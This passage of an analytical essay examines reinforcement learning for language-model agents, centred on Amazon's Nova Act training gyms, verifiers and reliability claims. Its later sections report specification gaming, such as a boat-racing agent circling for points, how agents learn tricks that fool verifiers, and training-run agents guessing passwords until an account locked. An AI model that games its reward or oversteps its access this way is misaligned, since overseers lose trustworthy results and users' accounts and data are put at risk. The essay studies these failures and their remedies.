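Most of these experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran RL on a base model with a trillion parameters and reported an early phase of discovery followed by a long phase of sharpening. But they described the discovery phase as unlocking "dormant pathways", which sounds a lot like finding abilities the model already had. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) also suggests that RL draws on existing abilities. It found that RL changed which answers the model gave, but not how the model internally represented errors in arithmetic.

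There is no natural cut-off for how rare a solution can be and still count as "already there" in the base model. Making a very rare solution common is a real achievement, even if the base model could have produced it by chance. AlphaGo, for example, played a 1-in-10,000 move against Lee Sedol. Someone could say that RL had discovered nothing, because 50,000 samples from a perfect imitator of human players would almost certainly include that move, but a player gets one move at a time and has to know which of the 50,000 to choose.

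The dispute matters less for agents because they need to succeed on the first attempt. An agent can't file the same expense claim 256 times and keep the best one, for example. Even on the most sceptical reading, RL improves first-attempt success, so Yue and colleagues weaken Luan's claim about new knowledge but not his case for reliability.

### How far more computing power goes

Luan told Heath that AI progress comes as a series of S-curves that each rise quickly and then level off. Pretraining was the first, RL with verifiable rewards was the second, and he expected agents to be next.

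The second curve does seem to have that shape. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to measure how performance grows with RL training. An S-shaped curve fitted to the beginning of a long run could predict the later part. Some changes to their recipe, ScaleRL, raised the level at which the curve flattens, while others only helped the model reach the same level sooner.

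The starting model matters too. Tang and colleagues found that their trillion-parameter model learned more from each example than a 104-billion-parameter version, and reached a higher ceiling. More RL is therefore no substitute for pretraining. Repeating the same problems isn't enough either. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, success on the training problems kept rising after the fifth pass, from 69% to 77%, while the score on new problems stayed at about 72%.

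### The mathematics results of late 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. In November the start-up Physical Superintelligence used a non-public Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that human experts had understood the proof and that the proof checker Lean had certified it.

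These results settle one question in Luan's favour. Systems built on language models can find important things that nobody had written down.

These results don't show how much RL contributed. The systems combine pretraining with later training and use a great deal of computation while they work, and Physical Superintelligence ran its model inside a research system for days. To measure RL's contribution, someone would have to test the same model without its RL training on the same problems, with the same tools and computing time. Outsiders can't do that with models the companies haven't released.

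Mathematics is also unusually well suited to RL, and has become more so. DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training because it was hard to tell whether they were correct. Writing a proof in Lean removes that difficulty because software can check it, but no equivalent exists for a legal opinion or a diagnosis.

### One answer and many actions

GRPO also shows why Luan's distinction between one-step maths answers and many-step agent tasks matters for training. It gives a whole attempt a single advantage. If an agent's only mistake in a 93-step workflow is at step 60 and the attempt fails, the attempt gets a negative advantage, and training makes the 92 correct actions less likely along with the wrong one. Over enough attempts, training should still favour the correct actions, because they also appear in successful attempts. But the agent needs many attempts, and each takes much longer to run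 than a maths answer takes to check.

DeepSeek ran into a mild form of this problem with software engineering. Guo and colleagues wrote that they did little large-scale RL on such tasks because evaluating each attempt took so long, and that R1 was not much better at them than DeepSeek-V3.

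## Training agents in simulated computer environments

Luan expected agents to bring the next S-curve in AI progress. He told Heath that Amazon could join the leading labs if it was the first to find the recipe for training them, especially without verifiable rewards.

Heath introduced the interview by saying that Luan thought progress on AI models was slowing down. In the interview, less than a week after GPT-5's release, Luan denied it. He said pretraining gains had become harder to get, but that whenever one curve flattens, another starts to rise.

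Almost no evidence could count against this account, because a stalled method would only mean that the next curve is due. Luan also made a forecast with a date, which is easier to check. He thought his lab was less than a year from a GPT-like breakthrough for agents trained with RL.

### Practice in copies of office software

Besides accounting and medical records, the lab's gyms covered customer databases like Salesforce and programs for designing machine parts. In each gym, the model proposes a goal, such as recording the depreciation on a delivery van. It tries to reach the goal, checks whether it succeeded, and gets a reward if it did. Training then makes the successful actions more likely.

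Luan called this self-play, after the method behind AlphaGo. AlphaGo played against earlier versions of itself, so its opponents improved as it did and the games stayed hard enough to learn from. An accounting program has no opponent or winner, so training in one resembles self-play only in that the model sets its own exercises. A model rewarded for reaching goals it chose itself would earn the most reward by choosing easy ones.

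Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and colleagues proposed a way round this in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (2017). One copy of the program, Alice, does something in the environment, and another copy, Bob, has to repeat or undo it. Alice gets a larger reward when Bob takes longer than she did, so she learns to set tasks that are a little too hard for him. A program can check Bob's work by comparing the final state with the one he had to reach. But Alice might set Bob the task of changing 20 random cells in a spreadsheet, which is hard and easy to check but not useful. Luan didn't tell Heath how his lab kept the model's goals both difficult and useful.

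The basic idea goes back to OpenAI's Gym and Universe projects. In Universe, agents practised on Flash games using a screen, mouse and keyboard. Those agents mostly started from random parameters, while Amazon's started from a language model, which Luan thought was now smart enough to practise useful tasks. When he left Amazon, Luan wrote that the lab had scaled up training recipes from Adept, according to CRN's *Amazon AI Lab Head, Nova Act Creator And Former OpenAI Exec Departs*.

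### Who decides whether the agent succeeded

Luan's description, in which the model judges its own attempt, is hard to reconcile with his lab's published guidance. Amazon AGI Lab's *A practical recipe for training computer-use agents with RL* warned that if a verifier rewards failures or rejects successes, RL will optimise for those mistakes.

Amazon Science's *The unseen work of building reliable AI agents* describes a much stricter check. Each task's specification lists the changes the agent must and must not make to the software's database. If the task is to send an email, the database must contain exactly one new email record, and every unrelated record must be unchanged. The agent gets no credit for just appearing to click the send button.

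These are verifiable rewards. The lab was extending the method behind DeepSeek's R1 to office software, with a database check in place of an answer key. That is valuable, but it isn't the recipe for training agents without verifiable rewards that Luan hoped would put Amazon ahead of its competitors. Neither post explains how a goal the model has just made up would get a specification.

The warning about noisy verifiers also needs a qualification. Suppose the verifier wrongly rewards a fraction f of failed attempts and wrongly rejects a fraction g of successful ones. If the agent really succeeds with probability p, then:

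expected reward = f + (1 − f − g)p

If the verifier accepts 5% of failed attempts (f) and rejects 10% of successful ones (g), the expected reward is 0.05 + 0.85p, where p is the agent's success rate. The reward still rises as the agent improves, so random verifier mistakes slow learning but don't misdirect it. Mistakes that the agent can learn to cause are the danger. If honest work on a hard task succeeds 30% of the time and some trick fools the verifier every time, training will favour the trick. I expect agents that judge their own work to be especially vulnerable, because a misunderstanding that leads to an error can also stop the agent from noticing it.

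Exact checks have the opposite weakness. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) found that rule-based checks in common benchmarks tend to under-report how often web agents succeed. For example, an agent that saves a draft before sending an email might fail the check because the specification didn't account for drafts.

### The lab's recipe

The lab wanted five things from a gym:

- **Realism.** Pages must look and behave enough like the real web for the agent's skills to carry over.
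- **Room to explore.** Buttons that the task doesn't need should still work. Otherwise the agent learns one ideal path and fails as soon as it leaves it.
- **Varied data.** A shop with many products and layouts supports many different tasks, and makes it harder for the agent to memorise its way through.
- **Correct verifiers.**
- **Stability.** Time-outs and faulty resets make training erratic.

It found that most of what the model learned came from well-designed tasks. "Buy a shirt" is too vague to be a good task. "Buy the cheapest blue cotton shirt available in size M" makes the agent search, filter and compare prices over several pages, and it gives the verifier something definite to check.

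The lab also tracked how often the model succeeded at each task and concentrated on those it completed roughly 30% to 70% of the time. GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used, shows why this helps, because it learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same reward. In a group of eight attempts, this happens less than 1% of the time if the model's success rate is 50%, but 66% of the time if it is 5%. Those wasted attempts use a lot of compute when a single attempt at a web task can take hundreds of steps.

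Long attempts create two further problems. A late mistake can make training discourage all the correct steps before it, so the lab gave partial credit for reaching milestones that the verifier can detect. Long failures can also outweigh everything else in the training loss, so the lab adjusted the loss to prevent this.

The other comes from using one program to run the agent and another to update it. If slightly different numerical settings make the two programs' probabilities for each token differ by 0.1%, always in the same direction, then over 5,000 tokens their probabilities for the whole attempt will differ by a factor of nearly 150. The lab recommended making the two programs' arithmetic match and weighting each attempt by the ratio of the two probabilities, with a cap on the weight to keep training stable.

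In the most surprising result, the lab gave a model extra training on maths and coding problems alone, without a gym, and its performance on an internal set of web tasks often improved. For example, when the model had to find customer reviews on an unfamiliar site, it was more likely to guess that they were under a marketing menu. Without the extra training, it tended to keep scrolling and then give up. This supports Luan's view that reasoning carries over to fuzzier work. But the lab compared the model with the same model before the extra training, so the result doesn't show whether practice on websites would have helped more.

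### How reliable Nova Act was

Amazon published its first numbers with the March 2025 preview of Nova Act. Amazon AGI Lab's *Introducing Amazon Nova Act* reported scores above 90% on internal tests of individual skills that other models struggle with, such as picking dates and closing pop-ups. It also gave results on three public tests of whether a model can find and use the right part of a web page. Amazon ran these tests itself, including those on its rivals' models.

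| Test | Nova Act | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | OpenAI's computer-use agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot Web Text | 93.9% | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| ScreenSpot Web Icon | 87.9% | 85.4% | 80.6% |
| GroundUI Web | 80.5% | 82.5% | 82.3% |

Finishing a job takes much more than finding the right button. If a workflow needs five such skills and each works 90% of the time, the workflow succeeds about 59% of the time. The preview was also an early version, and the announcement presented RL across many environments as what agents needed next. These scores are therefore weak evidence about the gyms.

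The December 2025 release is more relevant because Amazon had trained that version with RL in gyms. Amazon AGI Lab's *Building AI agents that actually work* said that customers were achieving 90% reliability on workflows such as updating a customer's record. *Build reliable AI agents for UI workflow automation with Amazon Nova Act*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gave a figure of over 90%. Neither described how reliability was measured. Luan had told Heath in August that businesses were seeing more than 95%, though he may have been talking about different customers and tasks.

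AWS's *Amazon Nova Act* (2025), the service's technical documentation, advised customers to measure reliability on their own workflows because they know best what counts as success. This is good advice, but it makes the "over 90%" figure hard to compare with other figures.

The service's reliability also depends on more than the model. Developers can split a workflow into small commands and write ordinary code for the delicate parts. Amazon's satellite internet business, Leo, has the agent carry out a website test once and then replays the recorded actions. Replaying is three times faster and doesn't use the model unless the site changes. Amazon also fine-tuned Nova Act on examples from human annotators. For these reasons, the customer figures can't show how much practice in gyms contributed.

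Amazon also said Nova Act did better than other models on WorkArena L1, a set of basic tasks in business software, and on both versions of REAL Bench. The original REAL Bench has 11 simulated websites. It scores an agent's actions by checking what changed in the site's stored data, and uses a language model to judge written answers. This setup is very close to how Amazon trained Nova Act, so a high score shows at most that practice in one set of simulators carries over to another.

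OSWorld tests agents on ordinary desktop programs. In September 2025 the automation company UiPath ranked second on a revised version, OSWorld-Verified, with an agent that used OpenAI's GPT-5. UiPath later reported in *What Screen Agent’s #1 OSWorld ranking means for UI automation* that it had reached first place with a score of 67.1%, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. People completed about 72% of the tasks in the original version, according to *OSWorld* (Xie and colleagues, 2024). UiPath's score was far from the 99% that Luan was aiming for, though the best agents of December 2026 can probably do better, since Anthropic and OpenAI have released several newer generations of models.

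### Gaming the reward

Luan once cited OpenAI's Flash-game agents, which finished levels by slipping through walls, as evidence that AI can have original ideas. Safety researchers call this specification gaming, or earning the reward in a way the designers didn't intend. Both descriptions are fair. The agents found something new, but only because the games' rules didn't match what the designers wanted.

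In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described a better-known case from the same period at OpenAI. An agent played a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. Instead of finishing the race, it circled in a lagoon and hit the same three targets as they reappeared. It kept catching fire and crashing into other boats, yet it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

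Office software offers many more such openings. AWS's *Best practices for multi-turn reinforcement learning in Amazon SageMaker AI* noted that the more ways an agent has to act, the more ways it has to satisfy the reward without doing the task. An agent that has to clear a queue of complaints could close them all unanswered. A database check would catch this only if someone had thought to require replies. If the verifier misses the cheating, each instance counts as a success and raises the agent's measured reliability.

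### From simulated sites to real ones

The lab had good reasons to keep half-trained agents off the live web, where they might delete data or buy something for $5,000. Websites also change overnight, which can make a correct example misleading. But a simulator prepares an agent only for the problems its builders included.

In the talk *From RL to IRL*, Mishra (2026), a researcher at the lab, gave two examples from early training runs. One agent had to submit an expense. It typed the right amount, but its session had expired and a sign-in page appeared. The agent guessed at the password until the account was blocked. Another agent clicked a "Submit" button inside an advertisement, landed on a different website and began filling in personal details. The word "sponsored" was part of an image, so it was missing from the page code that the agent received with its screenshot.

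Mishra's main remedy was to make the simulators messier, with slow pages, moving layouts, pop-ups and expired sessions. When the simulator breaks down, the lab can pass the error to the agent so that it practises recovering. Mishra also recommended basing rewards on how the agent completes a task as well as whether it does. An agent that submits an expense report but also emails a resignation letter to the chief executive shouldn't get full marks. Software around the model can block risky actions or return control to the user. In a later run, the agent chose the right button and handed the sign-in page over to the user, but a single demonstration doesn't show how often the remedies work.

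The lab found many of these gaps by watching agents fail with internal customers and outside partners, and then added the failures to the training. This is sensible, but it supports Sutton and Javed's complaint that engineers have to keep correcting the simulator. However, in March 2025 the lab reported that early versions of Nova Act seemed to handle web games despite no training on video games. It showed a demonstration but gave no success rate.

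Realistic environments are also expensive to build. Jason Laster, who led the building of the gyms, argued in PodRocket's *Building Reinforcement Learning (RL) Gyms to Shape Agent Learning with Jason Laster* that simulations that reproduce every quirk of an interface matter more than thousands of basic ones. In *The rise of reinforcement learning gyms and the future of agentic AI*, the venture capital firm Norwest identified human expertise as the most expensive part of building a good environment. An engineer can copy an accounting program's screens but needs an accountant to judge which entries are correct.

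Luan answered that Amazon already had the expertise. He told Heath that the company had teams doing nearly every kind of work found in a large business, from procurement to medical care, and that they could provide private data and environments. That access was an advantage over start-ups, and he gave it up when he left Amazon.

### The forecast and Luan's departure

Luan made his forecast in August 2025, so the breakthrough should have come by August 2026. He didn't define it precisely, but his comparison with GPT suggests he meant a model that practises in many simulators and can then handle software it has never seen, much as GPT-3 could attempt tasks it hadn't been trained for.

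The forecast was wrong for Amazon's own lab, whose Nova Act fell short of it. In its December 2025 documentation, AWS described Nova Act as a service for four kinds of browser work: filling in forms, finding and extracting information, shopping and booking, and testing websites. AWS limited the agent to 100 steps per task and cautioned that it had no inherent knowledge of a customer's internal tools.

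By the time Luan left Amazon in February 2026, three of the four Adept co-founders who had joined with him had already left, according to GeekWire. In July, The Next Web's *Amazon just shut its AGI Lab*, citing The Information, reported that Amazon had closed the lab as part of wider layoffs. In *Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report* (Millward, 2026), an Amazon spokesperson said the company was cutting some roles in its AGI organisation to focus on what mattered most to customers.

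The closure is weak evidence against Luan's method. Amazon had reorganised its AI work in late 2025, and both Luan and the head of its wider AGI effort had left before the layoffs. A company can drop promising research because it costs too much or because it can buy the results elsewhere, and Amazon had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic.

Luan wrote in his farewell post that, with AGI so close, he wanted to spend all his time teaching AI systems "brand new capabilities." He said he had a bet on what would come next but did not say what it was.
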